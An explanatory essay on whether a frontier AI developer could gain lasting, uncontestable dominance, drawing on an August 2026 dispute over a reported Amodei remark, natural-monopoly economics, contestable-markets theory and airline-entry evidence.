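# Could any frontier AI developer achieve lasting dominance that no rival can contest?

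## What would lasting, uncontestable dominance mean?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the most prominent are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. Their models write software, analyse documents, carry out research and operate computers for users. Few companies try to build such models because they cost so much. With so few competitors, the question is whether one developer could pull so far ahead that no existing rival or newcomer could threaten it. Economists can draw on tools developed to study similar questions about railways, telephone networks and software. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) has tests for when a firm has become too strong for its rivals to constrain. AI adds a complication because the models may come to improve themselves.

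### The dispute of August 2026

The question became a public dispute in August 2026, when Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, said on the technology podcast *All-In* that several trusted people had passed on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics* gives the remark as "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker did not claim to have heard Amodei say it, and did not name his sources.

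Anthropic denies the story. Anthropic employee Sholto Douglas called it "completely false", and the company's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called it "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Baker thanked Douglas for the correction but added that many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and found it believable because it fitted Amodei's public statements about AI. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and President Trump's former AI adviser, later pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the claim.

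Amodei did reply on the wider subject, arguing in a post on X that AI by its structure "tends to concentrate power", and that regulation is not the cause. He attributed this to the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on). Kahn also reports that Amodei added that this is very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist, though neither of Amodei's two long posts contains that sentence. The distinction is a good one either way, because a market can concentrate from twenty firms to three and stay there.

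Besides issuing a denial, Douglas complained that the same critics describe Anthropic as a company with no protection from competitors and, in the next sentence, as one that might outlast every other company on earth. The fullest record of the exchange is a Chinese translation by 瓦砾村夫 (2026), in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*. In it Douglas also calls AI the most competitive market in the world. That may well be true, but fierce rivalry in 2026 is compatible with one firm being dominant in 2032, because firms often compete hardest where they expect the winner to keep the prize. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), its new guidance on abuse by dominant firms, define "winner-takes-all" dynamics as a mix of features, such as scale economies, network effects (a product gains value as more people use it) and switching costs, that make a dominant firm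 likely "in the medium to long run".

Baker's story is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, because it is second-hand, unsourced and denied. Anthropic's own prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on 26 October, suggests the opposite. A firm must publish this document before selling shares to the American public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research behind more capable AI systems. Lawyers write such filings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so gloomy statements in them are weaker evidence of what the company believes. Still, a company that expects to need a breakthrough to keep up does not seem to take its dominance for granted.

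The remark also combines the forecast that a single company will dominate frontier AI with the forecast that this company will then absorb the rest of the economy, from airlines to lunch delivery. Someone could accept the first forecast and find the second absurd.

### How large, how long, and who could end it

Businesses often get ahead of their rivals but rarely become unassailable. Telling the two apart requires knowing how large the lead is, how long it lasts, and whether anyone could end it.

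Competition lawyers usually start with a company's share of sales. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) explains that under the European guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% share, though not impossible. American courts have set a higher threshold. The U.S. Department of Justice noted in a 2008 report, which it withdrew the following year, that courts finding monopoly power had done so at shares of at least 50%, and typically well above that. A company's share depends on how the market is defined. A developer might have most of the sales of AI coding tools, a third of all sales of AI models and a tiny fraction of the world's spending on software.

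Duration is harder to pin down for AI than for railways. The same report adds that the power must be durable and "much more than merely fleeting", but it doesn't give a number of years. A sensible minimum for frontier AI is several generations of models, which means years, since new ones appear every few months. People often confuse how far behind the nearest rival is with how long that gap lasts. A developer that stayed three months ahead for ten years would have a lasting lead, even if three months is a small gap. Whether it is small depends on how much AI improves in that time, which is one reason the prospect of AI-driven research matters so much to the question of dominance.

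Whether anyone could end the lead is the most demanding test, because sales figures don't show this. A developer might hold 70% of the market for six years because rivals cannot challenge it. It might also hold that share because rivals can, so it cuts prices and improves its models every quarter and would lose its customers within a year if it stopped. Telling these cases apart requires judging what would happen if the leader stopped improving its models or raised its prices. The Justice Department asks whether a firm could keep charging well above competitive prices without losing its position as existing rivals expand or new ones enter. The European Commission also considers the bargaining power of buyers, since a large enough customer can pay for a new competitor to be set up.

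Besides individual rivals, newcomers and customers, governments and coalitions of rivals could also end a lead. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay written in response to the August quarrel, describes a race between a company gaining power and everyone it threatens, who need time to notice, overcome their rivalries and act together. A company that wins this race has reached what the essay calls "escape velocity". The essay's historical examples are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which all expanded quickly but fell once their enemies had had time to combine.

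The model usefully explains why pace could matter more than size, but the evidence offered for it is less convincing. One piece of evidence is the growth of Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. That growth has since slowed. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, in a quarter when the company struggled relative to OpenAI and others. Another is a supposed first coalition against Anthropic, the open letter of July 2026 in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice from a company, so it is weak evidence that the signatories would make sacrifices together.

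### Market share, capability and power over governments

People who argue about AI dominance often mean different things by it. Some mean a high market share. Others mean having the most capable model by some margin. Still others, including many who worry about political power, mean a position that no government can check. The essay on escape velocity uses "hegemon" for an entity that no rival or coalition of rivals can effectively constrain. One company might achieve all three, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the others.

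Sales and capability did not move together in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz describes it as a rough patch for the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to competitors', with users unhappy about several releases and impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. About 80% of that revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and a business that has built a model into its daily work does not switch as soon as a better one appears. Kahn reports that in August OpenAI had not yet released Astra and was tightening its security controls partly because the model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. Any lead in capability that Astra gave OpenAI that month therefore brought in no sales.

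A company that leads in capability is still subject to state power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Foreign nationals needed a licence to use them, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for every user. The restriction was temporary, and the escape-velocity essay treats Anthropic's record in its disputes with Washington as a sign of unusual bargaining strength. But a company is some way from being a hegemon if an order from one department can lead it to withdraw its flagship product worldwide. Baker wrote that the main risk to Anthropic a few months earlier had been nationalisation.

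A company with a high market share can also be under tight outside control. A town's water company may supply every household and still need a regulator's permission to raise its prices.

A developer could conceivably escape government control without a large share of the market, though no real case exists. It might stop selling access to its best model and use it privately to trade, run its own businesses or break into computer systems. Its share of AI sales would fall to zero while its power grew. Competition authorities would have trouble even describing the problem, because they start from a market in which the firm sells something. European law also forbids a company to abuse dominance, but not to become dominant through its own skill. A developer could therefore win an overwhelming share lawfully, and the law would apply only to what it did next.

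### The layers of the industry

A frontier developer sits in the middle of a supply chain, and a company can dominate one level of it while depending on another.

Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to train and run AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom. Amazon and AMD also have competing designs, and Huawei is the main Chinese supplier. The next layer is cloud computing companies, which fill data centres with these chips and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, followed by Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave. SpaceX now also rents out capacity at its Colossus sites.

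The models are the layer above the cloud. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) names Google and OpenAI as Anthropic's two biggest rivals among sellers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. Meta and SpaceX also train large models. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley in July by approaching American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Applications, the products that people open, are the top layer. They include Microsoft's Copilot, software-building tools such as Lovable, and the developers' own products, such as ChatGPT and Claude.

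Google operates in all four layers. Anthropic owns little below its models and has to buy the rest. Futurum Group lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's chips. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at about $800 billion, nearly twelve times its annualised third-quarter revenue, though the payments fall over many years. Anthropic therefore relies on Google, which sells a rival model, for its most important input. This gives Google leverage over Anthropic as well as a stake in its success.

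Not all forecasts of concentration have a single winner. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) discusses a future in which those two developers control most of the world's usable compute, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If that happens, the industry will be far more concentrated than it is today, but it will still have two competing leaders.

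### Training, inference and three kinds of cost

The number of developers a market can support depends heavily on their costs, and a bakery illustrates the main ideas. A baker might spend $50,000 on months of experiments to perfect a new loaf and $20,000 on an oven. After that, each loaf costs $1 in flour, energy and labour.

The $70,000 is a fixed cost because the baker pays it whether the shop sells one loaf or a hundred thousand. The $1 is the marginal cost, the expense of making one more loaf. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the marginal cost and *q* the number of loaves, the average cost of a loaf is *F*/*q* + *c*. That comes to $8 at 10,000 loaves and $1.70 at 100,000. A baker who sells 100,000 loaves can charge $2 and make a profit, while one who sells 10,000 at that price loses $6 on every loaf.

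Sunk cost, which people often confuse with fixed cost, is the part of the spending that the baker could not get back by closing the shop. If the oven would sell for $15,000 second-hand, only $5,000 of its price is sunk. All of the $50,000 spent on experiments is sunk. A newcomer deciding whether to open across the street has to risk that money, while the established baker has already spent it and has no reason to count it when setting tomorrow's price.

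Training a model is like developing the recipe, and it produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights or parameters. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer a user, is like baking a loaf. Releasing open weights is like printing the recipe in the newspaper. Anyone may then bake the loaf, but only with an oven, and the owner of a thousand ovens gains more than the owner of one. For this reason, Amodei objects to treating open weights as a cure for concentration, arguing that they shift power towards whoever has the most compute. A rival can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation and is like buying the loaves and working out the recipe from the taste. Anthropic itself says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

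A frontier developer spends much more than the baker. Training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026). Chips and data centres are like the oven, because they have other uses and other buyers. The electricity used in a training run and the salaries spent on failed experiments are like the baker's months of trials. Unlike a good bread recipe, which lasts for generations, a frontier model falls behind within months, so the developer must keep paying for new ones.

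Korinek and Vipra's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) derived a strong tendency towards concentration from the same ingredients. They argued that training is expensive but the marginal cost of deploying a finished model is very low, so the average cost keeps falling as a developer serves more users. The claim about training has held up well, but the one about marginal cost needs more care than it did in 2023, because newer models often use more compute by reasoning at length before they answer or running for hours on a single task. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out from the figures in the prospectus that Anthropic's quarterly revenue has only recently overtaken its compute costs. Those costs cover both training and inference, so they do not reveal what one more answer costs, but they do show that an AI developer's costs keep growing with its business much more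 than an ordinary software company's do. The larger the share of those costs that comes from serving users, the less a developer saves by being large.

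## Is building frontier models a natural monopoly?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could, however they divide it. This property is called subadditivity. If *C*(*q*) is the cost of producing *q* units, costs are subadditive at a total quantity *Q* when *C*(*Q*) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂) for every pair of positive quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂ that add up to *Q*.

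Suppose training a frontier model costs $1 billion and answering every query in the market costs another $5 billion. One developer could serve the whole market for $6 billion. Two developers would spend $7 billion between them, however they split the queries, because each would have to train a model. More generally, with a fixed cost *F* and a constant cost *c* per query, one firm spends *F* + *cQ* to answer *Q* queries and two firms spend 2*F* + *cQ*, so a single firm always saves *F*.

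Until the end of the 1970s, economists used a narrower test for natural monopoly, which required average cost to keep falling across the whole range of demand. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* traces this test to Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook. Falling average cost guarantees subadditivity, but one firm can still be the cheapest supplier after its average cost starts to rise. For example, a factory might make 100 units for $100 and 120 units for $126. Its average cost rises from $1 to $1.05, but if opening a second factory costs $50 before it makes anything, building one wouldn't save money. A large AI developer's average cost per answer could likewise rise as it grows and still be lower than if two smaller developers split the work.

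### The case for one supplier

If frontier AI is a natural monopoly, paying for a second developer wastes money. The traditional remedy is to keep the single firm intact and regulate its prices and service, as governments did with railways, electricity grids and telephone networks. Before ChatGPT's release, Narechania (2022) proposed this remedy for some machine-learning applications in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*. He thought natural monopoly most likely where development and optimisation costs are especially high and network effects especially strong. He expected the average cost of a query to keep falling as use grew.

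Narechania also conceded in 2022 that although software can be expensive to write, the expense may seem trivial next to that of a power plant and an electric grid, so competition between software firms wastes less than competition between utilities. That argument is weaker now that frontier models cost more to train. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. At that pace, the compute would cost roughly $3.8 billion in 2026, about as much as a large power station.

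In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) applied the natural monopoly argument to models like ChatGPT's. They concluded that in some fields, and perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) are likely to emerge for each class of application, such as language or image generation. They worried about quality as well as price, since a flaw in the only language model would affect every product built on it. Their forecast is hard to prove wrong because "one or a few" covers both a monopoly, which leaves customers no rival to switch to, and the present contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which does.

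The first version of Korinek and Vipra's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* predicted that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. The argument relied on economies of scale and also on economies of scope, which exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could make one each. Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into pre-training a general model, fine-tuning it for each area of use, which costs much less, and running it. If pre-training costs $1 billion and each fine-tuning costs $20 million, one developer can build a medical model and a programming model for $1.04 billion. Two specialists starting from nothing would spend $2.04 billion between them.

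Economies of scope strengthen the case for concentration because they remove the niches in which small firms usually survive. A specialist in legal AI has to compete with a company that spreads its training costs over programmers, doctors and people planning holidays. But the specialist can pay a developer for access to a general model, or fine-tune an open-weight one. Economies of scope therefore threaten firms that train their own general models much more than firms that sell products built on existing ones.

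### The price war

When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first version of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together had 69% of spending on generative AI. By the time Korinek and Vipra revised the paper in November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months.

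Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra thought this was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price only just covers the cost of producing one more unit. Customers benefit greatly, but no seller earns back what it spent on training.

A price war between AI developers is consistent with a natural monopoly. While such a market still has too many sellers, they should compete the price down to running costs, so that none recovers its fixed costs and eventually all but one give up. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few of them became dominant. They think rising investment requirements already played an important part in the 2024 deals, resembling takeovers, that Microsoft, Amazon and Google made with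 the smaller developers Inflection, Adept and Character.ai.

The leading developers have not yet had a shake-out. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) found in June that large language models had kept improving while prices fell, and that the technology giants faced some competition from specialised providers. It also warned that the structure of AI markets creates significant risks for competition. A couple of years without a shake-out is only modest evidence against natural monopoly, since investors who expect a large enough return can fund losses for a long time.

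Korinek and Vipra argue that as training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, but that the market is growing too. They could not tell whether training costs or the market would grow faster. If customers pay $13 billion for AI that costs $5 billion to run, the remaining $8 billion can support eight developers with fixed costs of $1 billion each, provided that competition doesn't push prices down. If both the $8 billion and the fixed cost per developer tripled, there would still be room for eight, but if only the fixed cost tripled, there would be room for just two.

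### How much a second developer costs

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* that the industry is fiercely competitive, entry costs are falling, training is cheap relative to the size of the market, and buyers want different things from different models. They also expect rivals to catch up with each new model cheaply within months, and doubt that user data gives the leader much of an advantage.

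Goldstein and Salib argue that the fixed cost of training a model is too small relative to demand to exclude rivals. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while running ChatGPT might cost around $5 billion and OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. These figures are loose, and the training cost is openly speculative.

That may be right, but costs can still be subadditive. With these figures, one developer is $1 billion cheaper than two. The ratio changes how much that saving matters, as some invented variations on the same figures show.

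| Fixed cost per developer | Cost of answering all queries | Total with one developer | Total with two | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| $1 billion | $50 billion | $51 billion | $52 billion | 2% |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | 67% |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion | $70 billion | 17% |

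When inference makes up most of the total cost, a second developer adds so little to it that even slight benefits from competition would justify the extra cost. A small inefficiency in the larger firm would end the natural monopoly altogether. If inference costs $50 billion and each developer has a fixed cost of $1 billion, two developers are cheaper than one once size raises the single developer's cost per answer by more than 2%, for example through slow management. Higher chip prices alone wouldn't have this effect, because two developers answering the same queries would need about as many chips in total and would push up the price just as much.

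Goldstein and Salib use the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once it reaches capacity, a second firm might build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. The comparison leaves out that an AI developer that runs out of capacity can copy its finished model to another data centre, whereas a new competitor needs both the data centre and a model of its own. This makes frontier AI closer to a natural monopoly than ping-pong ball manufacturing is.

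The larger problem is what to count as the fixed cost. The $1 billion is an estimate for training one model. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of pre-training costs usually cover only the final run and leave out the trial runs. A developer also has to pay its researchers and fund ideas that fail. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the losses of frontier developers mainly to massive investment in research, development and growth. If a rival has to match that investment to stay at the frontier, it belongs in the fixed cost, and the third row of the table may be a better description than the first. No public figures separate these costs well enough to show which row fits better.

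Inference has become too large a cost to ignore. Narechania and Sitaraman observed in 2024 that answering one query is cheap but answering millions requires substantial resources. The economist Catherine Tucker, interviewed for Technology Policy Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Competition Policy with Catherine Tucker*, said that AI seemed to combine high fixed costs with potentially high marginal costs, unlike the digital businesses familiar to economists. She expected this to be temporary. Models that reason at length and work for hours have since worked against that expectation, because a lower price per word does not reduce the bill if a task uses many times more words. If Tucker is right in the long run, cheap inference would give AI the cost structure of ordinary software and strengthen the case for natural monopoly.

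### Different models for different buyers

The calculations so far assume that different developers' answers are interchangeable. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) made that assumption explicit in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a study for the research institute RAND. They defined a natural monopoly as a market in which one firm can supply a homogeneous product at the lowest total cost, and listed similar products as a criterion alongside economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs and network effects. They counted compute for training, data and research as fixed costs, and inference as a less significant variable cost.

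The arguments from economies of scale, economies of scope and sunk costs still fit frontier AI well. The treatment of inference is outdated, and the claim that products are similar is doubtful. Goldstein and Salib note that some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at code and another at mathematics. Customers may therefore pay for both, even if one is cheaper or better on average.

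The leaderboard scores are consistent with this. A model that wins 55% of comparisons might be almost identical to its rival, or it might be much better at half of all tasks and much worse at most of the rest.

One company can sell different products, as a car maker sells both vans and sports cars. Because of economies of scope, one developer could adapt a single base model into a patient tutor and a terse programmer for less than two developers would spend. Variety therefore protects a second developer only when its model differs in a way the leader cannot easily copy, such as by using a research approach the leader has rejected. Some buyers may also want models from more than one company, so that one company's outage or price rise does not stop their work.

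### A fixed cost that keeps coming back

A frontier developer has to repeat its research and training for every generation of models, whereas a railway company lays its track once and uses it for decades. A second developer therefore adds to the industry's costs with every generation. If *F* is $10 billion and a new generation arrives every year, a second developer that stays at the frontier costs the industry an extra $50 billion over five years.

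Goldstein and Salib respond by imagining a railway whose construction costs halve every eight months, the rate at which they say training costs have been falling. A competitor could soon build a parallel line for very little. They concede that the second line would still be somewhat wasteful, because the first company could serve everyone more efficiently, but they argue that the waste would soon become insignificant. They therefore disagree with Narechania less about whether a single supplier would be cheapest than about whether the saving is large enough to matter. Their argument holds for a rival that only wants to match last year's model. At the frontier, however, developers have so far spent the savings from better methods on larger training runs, and the cost of training a frontier model has risen.

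Some of the repeated spending isn't waste. The formula for subadditivity compares two ways of making the same product, but nobody knows in advance how to make next year's best model. If two developers try different approaches, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 75%. A monopolist could fund both approaches, but it has less reason to without rivals. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that even experts are bad at forecasting how AI will develop, so the way to find out is to let many companies make large bets. They would leave even a true natural monopoly in AI unregulated for now, because they value the innovation more than the money saved by avoiding duplication.

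Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, charge little more than the cost of running their models, and make a profit of about 1%, or $100 billion. That would leave little money for research. Korinek and Vipra wrote that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of this decade. If frontier training ever costs that much, the four companies could not fund it from such small profits, so prices would have to rise or some of them would have to stop competing at the frontier.

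### Which firm, and for how long

Even if building frontier models is clearly a natural monopoly, meaning that one developer could serve the whole market most cheaply, that developer could be OpenAI, Google or a company that nobody has founded yet. The market also need not settle on the cheapest arrangement. Two developers can coexist for years if customers value their differences, or if a parent company pays for one of them out of other profits.

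The firm that wins may not keep its position, since subadditivity describes costs under one technology at one time. Railways had large cost advantages in the late nineteenth century and lost much of them to lorries from the 1920s. Narechania gives the similar example of wireless telephones, which became an adequate substitute for landlines. In AI, the change could also come from within the industry, because the leader has to build each new generation of models, as its rivals do. A different developer could be the cheapest single supplier in each generation. Even a developer that kept its position might have to hold its prices down if a newcomer could easily replace it.

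## Could the threat of entry restrain a single leader?

A monopolist may behave as if it had rivals when a newcomer could replace it at any moment. Around 1980 the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig built a theory of contestable markets on this idea. Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982) defines a market as perfectly contestable if entry is absolutely free and exit absolutely costless. Even a lone seller in such a market would earn only a normal return, meaning what its investors could get elsewhere. If frontier AI were perfectly contestable, one developer could hold the entire market for decades and still be unable to overcharge.

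### Hit-and-run entry

Free entry in this sense can still be expensive, but it requires that a newcomer can use the same techniques as the incumbent at the same cost, and that customers think as highly of its product. Costless exit means that a newcomer can recover what it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear, by selling its equipment or using it elsewhere. The theory also assumes that the newcomer makes its sales before the incumbent changes its price. Tye (1989) adds that customers must be perfectly informed and respond instantly.

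Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, serving customers costs $2 a unit, and customers buy 10 billion units during the year the model stays current. Training adds $1 to the cost of each unit, so the average cost is $3. A monopolist charging $3.50 would make a $5 billion profit. A newcomer could train an equally good model, charge $3.40, take every customer and make $4 billion in a year. If the monopolist cut its price after a month, the newcomer would keep that month's profit, sell the model for its remaining value and leave, which Baumol calls hit-and-run entry.

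Any price above $3 creates the same opportunity. If the monopolist charged $3.10, a newcomer charging $3.05 would make $500 million. At $3, a newcomer could not profit by undercutting it, so the monopolist charges $3, covers its costs and keeps the market. Waste also attracts newcomers. If poor management added $1 billion a year to the monopolist's costs, it would need to charge $3.10 to break even, and a better-run company could undercut it.

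Baumol also showed that a perfectly contestable market can settle only on the number of firms that supplies it most cheaply. He concluded that high concentration and a long absence of entry "may be signs of virtue, not of vice". If frontier AI is a natural monopoly, contestability would therefore lead to a single developer. The threat of entry would keep that developer's prices down, but customers would still have no second developer to buy from.

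### When the money is sunk

Now suppose that nobody would buy a second-hand model, so the whole $10 billion is sunk. If a newcomer enters, the incumbent is better off selling at any price above $2 than losing its customers, so competition pushes the price towards $2. A newcomer that foresees this will not enter, because it would recover little of its $10 billion. The incumbent can then charge $3.50, $6, or as much as customers are willing to pay.

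Between these extremes, the highest price the incumbent can charge without attracting entry depends on how much of the newcomer's money is sunk and how quickly the incumbent reacts. If customers all switch at once, that price is 3 + *s*(1 − *t*)/*t* dollars, where *t* is the fraction of the year that passes before the incumbent cuts its price to $2, and *s* is the fraction of the model's remaining value that the newcomer loses by leaving at that point.

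| Time before the incumbent cuts its price | Nothing sunk | Half sunk | Everything sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Six months | $3.00 | $3.50 | $4.00 |
| Three months | $3.00 | $4.50 | $6.00 |
| One month | $3.00 | $8.50 | $14.00 |

The threat of entry fails when the incumbent responds quickly and the newcomer can't recover its investment on exit. If the incumbent responds in three months, for example, the newcomer has to earn back $10 billion on 2.5 billion units, which adds $4 a unit to the $2 serving cost. Either a slow incumbent or a full refund on exit is enough to hold the price at $3.

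### The objections

Shepherd (1995), in *Contestability vs. Competition*, objected that the theory's assumptions are extremely strict and that two of them conflict: that an entrant could take all of the incumbent's customers, and that the incumbent would not respond. An incumbent might ignore an entrant that takes 1% of its customers, but such a small entrant would do little to discipline it. An entrant that could take all of them would discipline it, but any incumbent would respond to a threat that large. Shepherd preferred the name "ultra-free entry" because "contest" suggests a fight, which the assumptions rule out.

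Martin Weitzman argued in 1983 that if no costs are sunk, there are no real economies of scale. A small shoe manufacturer could rent a huge factory for a day, make a year's supply of shoes at the lowest possible cost, and store them. Small firms could then produce as cheaply as large ones, so the monopoly that the threat of entry is supposed to restrain would never arise. This argument works for goods that can be stored, but an airline cannot store Tuesday's empty seats for Friday, and an AI developer cannot stockpile answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Amavilah (2012), in *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*, suggests for a similar reason that contestable markets theory may be most useful for perishable goods.

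Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds raised a more damaging objection the same year, that the theory's results could collapse if its conditions were only nearly true. By the formula above, an incumbent that cuts its price within a week of entry can charge $5.55, almost twice its average cost, even if a newcomer loses just 5% of its model's remaining value by leaving. Baumol had guessed in 1982 that the number of firms in an industry would not change sharply once conditions fell short of the ideal. The formula partly supports his optimism, since for any fixed reaction time the price limit falls smoothly to $3 as the sunk share falls to zero. But how small the sunk cost must be to keep the limit near $3 depends on how long the newcomer has to earn it back.

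Baumol answered the charge that his theory was unrealistic by saying that perfect contestability is a benchmark, like perfect competition, and that real markets are rarely if ever perfectly contestable. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a benchmark cannot show that a particular monopoly is harmless. Others nonetheless later used the theory to justify deregulation and even to defend monopolies as efficient, according to *William Baumol and Contestability*. Baumol advised the telephone monopoly AT&T for three decades from 1966 and developed the theory with economists at its Bell Laboratories. Shepherd, in *Concepts of Competition and Efficient Policy in the Telecommunications Sector*, pointedly attributed it to "Bell-related economists". AT&T's interest in the conclusion does not make the mathematics wrong, but it is a good reason to check the assumptions.

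In theory, a monopolist is also less secure than this history suggests. Baumol proved that when demand is growing and large facilities cost less per unit than small ones, even the cheapest possible supplier may be unable to set prices that keep every rival out. The incumbent builds for today's demand and later adds a smaller extension that costs more per unit. A newcomer that arrives later can build one large facility for the whole market and undercut it. If the incumbent charges more in the early years to pay for the extension, it attracts entry then instead. Demand for AI is growing. However, Baumol left out the newcomer's fear that the incumbent will cut its prices, which is strongest when the incumbent has already paid for its older facilities.

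### What happened when Southwest moved in

*Entry Contestability and Deregulated Airline Markets* (Whinston and Collins, 1992) found evidence against perfect contestability in the airline industry. Airlines had seemed to fit the theory best, because an aircraft can leave an unprofitable route and fly a different one the next day. But the share prices of established airlines fell when the low-cost carrier People Express entered their routes in 1984 and 1985. If those routes had been perfectly contestable, the incumbents would have been making no excess profit on them and would have had none to lose.

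That test measures the effect of actual entry. The effect of a threat is harder to isolate because nobody can directly observe how likely entry is. In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), Goolsbee and Syverson addressed this by studying the expansion of another low-cost carrier, Southwest. When Southwest began operating at Washington Dulles in 2006, it already flew from Cleveland to other cities, but it did not immediately fly between Dulles and Cleveland. United and Continental, which flew that route, could see that Southwest might soon start. Once Southwest operated at both ends of a route, it had an 18.5% chance of starting to fly the route in the next quarter, about 70 times higher than when it served only one end.

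Goolsbee and Syverson identified 704 routes that Southwest threatened in this way between 1993 and 2004, and Southwest had entered 533 of them by the end of the period. They compared seven major airlines' fares on these routes with what each airline had charged on the same route two to three years before the threat.

Fares had fallen by 17% by the time Southwest was operating at both airports but not yet flying the route. After Southwest entered, fares were eventually 29% lower, so more than half of the total fall came before entry. Lower airport costs do not seem to explain the early fall, because it was still 15% after Goolsbee and Syverson accounted for the incumbents' fares from the same airports to cities that Southwest did not serve. Fares at neighbouring airports barely changed. For instance, when Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway, incumbents did not cut fares on the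 equivalent route from O'Hare.

These results contradict perfect contestability, under which fares would already have been at average cost before Southwest threatened to enter. They do support the weaker claim that a threat of entry can restrain prices. In this case, the threat came from a successful airline that already had staff and gates at both airports. The mere possibility that some airline might one day fly the route had left fares high enough to fall by 17%.

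The evidence on why incumbents cut fares early is mixed. Goolsbee and Syverson found no significant cuts before Southwest arrived on 223 routes where it had announced its flights in advance, leaving incumbents little hope of keeping it out. That suggests the cuts on other routes were meant to deter it, but the data were too limited to establish a difference between the two groups of routes. Incumbents may also have been building customer loyalty before Southwest arrived. In either case, passengers got cheaper tickets for a while, but the airlines may have been trying to protect higher fares later.

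### Can anyone hit and run in frontier AI?

The newcomer in the worked example had a finished model from the first day. A real one has to hire researchers, obtain chips and train the model while the leader works on its next one. If a model is worth selling for a year and a newcomer takes nine months to match it, three months of sales remain. The newcomer would then need $6 a unit to recover its $10 billion, even if the leader never cut its price. It could instead aim to release a next-generation model at the same time as the leader. That would remove the delay but put it in a research race, spending $10 billion to match a model that nobody has seen, which is much riskier than quickly undercutting an overpriced product.

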